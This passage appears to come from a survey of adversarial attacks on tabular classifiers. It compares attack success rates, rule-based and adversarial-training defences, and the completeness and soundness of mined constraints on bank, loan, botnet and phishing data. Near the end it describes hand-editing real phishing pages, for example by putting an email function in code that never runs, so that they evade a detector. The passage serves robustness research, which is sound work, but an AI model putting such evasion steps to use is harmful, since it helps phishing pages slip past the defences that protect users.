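| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CaFA did best on all three datasets, and also on TabNet. PGD with a solver did better than the zero that Simonetto and colleagues reported, so repairing the result sometimes works. But the comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage, because Ben-Tov and colleagues gave it an l_inf bound of 100, which lets it move very far from the original record before the solver starts.

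Some of the low success rates may not reflect successful attacks, because they include the model's ordinary mistakes. The bank model had an error rate of 11%, and 88% of genuine bank records satisfied the constraints. If the model's errors are unrelated to whether a record satisfies the constraints, an attack that changed nothing would score about 10%, close to the results for C-PGD and MoEvA2.

Here too, repairing the result undid some of the attack's success. On the bank data, TabPGD changed the label of 77.1% of records before the solver ran, but only 54.5% still had a wrong label afterwards. The repair was worthwhile, though, because it raised the share of records that both had a wrong label and satisfied the constraints from 9.9% to 28.4%.

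Changing fewer features helps satisfy the constraints even without any rules, because unchanged features can't conflict with each other. On the phishing data, 19.3% of TabPGD's results before the repair were both misclassified and consistent with the constraints, compared with 47.4% when CWL0 reduced the number of changes.

### Do rules protect a model?

Exact rules only remove options, so they can't help an attacker who searches perfectly. How much they protect a real model is harder to measure, because they also make the search more difficult. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, Sheatsley and colleagues found low attack success rates under mined rules and concluded that rules make models more robust. Those earlier attacks succeeded on at most 60.0% of phishing records. CaFA succeeded on 87.6% under the same kind of rules, so a large part of the apparent protection was due to the weakness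 of the earlier attacks.

Simonetto and colleagues tried adding rules as a defence. They gave the model new features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average. An attacker who changes the existing features must keep the new ones consistent with them. This reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. C-PGD's success rate on the loan network also fell to 0%.

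The new features change the model but don't restrict what an attacker can submit, because the defender's system can calculate them itself. They are calculated with a function that jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so C-PGD's failure could be another case of gradient masking. MoEvA2's failure on the botnet network is stronger evidence, but it comes from one search method with a limited number of generations.

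Training on adversarial examples also helped. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the models on MoEvA2's feasible examples, the attack's success rate fell to 85.20% on the loan data and 0.8% on the botnet data. The training examples don't always have to be feasible. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that training with ordinary PGD raised the RLN loan network's robust accuracy under CAA from zero to 63.0%.

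Other networks did badly under the same training. Without an attack, TabNet's accuracy fell to zero on the loan data and rose to 99.5% on the URL data. These tests used records from only one class, such as phishing addresses, so a network that gives almost every input the same label can score near 0% or near 100%. This may partly explain TabNet's robust accuracy of 91.8% on the URL data.

### When the list of rules is incomplete

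A feasible success rate is reliable only if the list of rules is complete and correct. If a real rule is missing, the evaluator can count an impossible record as a success, and a false rule makes it reject attacks that would have worked.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both errors. Completeness is the share of genuine records that satisfy all the rules. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken records that the rules catch. They created each broken record by changing a value so that the record violated one of four known rules for the bank data.

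| Rules for the bank data | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules of the kind used by Sheatsley and colleagues | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The largest set catches every broken record but also rejects 86% of the genuine ones. With the same model throughout, CaFA's success on the bank data fell from about 78% to about 30% as the rule sets improved on a score that combines completeness and soundness. Feasible success rates measured under different lists of rules therefore can't be compared directly. The 87.6% under Sheatsley's kind of rules is also less impressive, since such rules caught fewer than one in twelve broken records on the bank data.

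Mining data can't reliably separate rules from strong correlations. One of the four "known" rules is that students are single and no older than 35, which 99.8% of the bank records satisfy. A married 40-year-old student would break this rule, but such people exist. Even a pattern with no exceptions in the data may only reflect who was sampled.

Mined constraints are also limited in form. A denial constraint compares values but doesn't add or multiply them, so it can't directly express the instalment formula or a total. For web pages, mining found simple dependencies, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones, such as that the proportions of empty links and external links can't add up to more than 100%.

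Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this in practice by altering 11 real phishing pages by hand, using the attack's output as instructions. For one page, the output specified an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and a function that sends data by email. They put the function in code that never runs, and the page looked and worked as before but evaded the detector.

They managed this for up to about 55% of the pages. CaFA did at least as well without the mined constraints, when it only kept the number of changes small, because the solver sometimes satisfied the mined constraints by breaking real ones.
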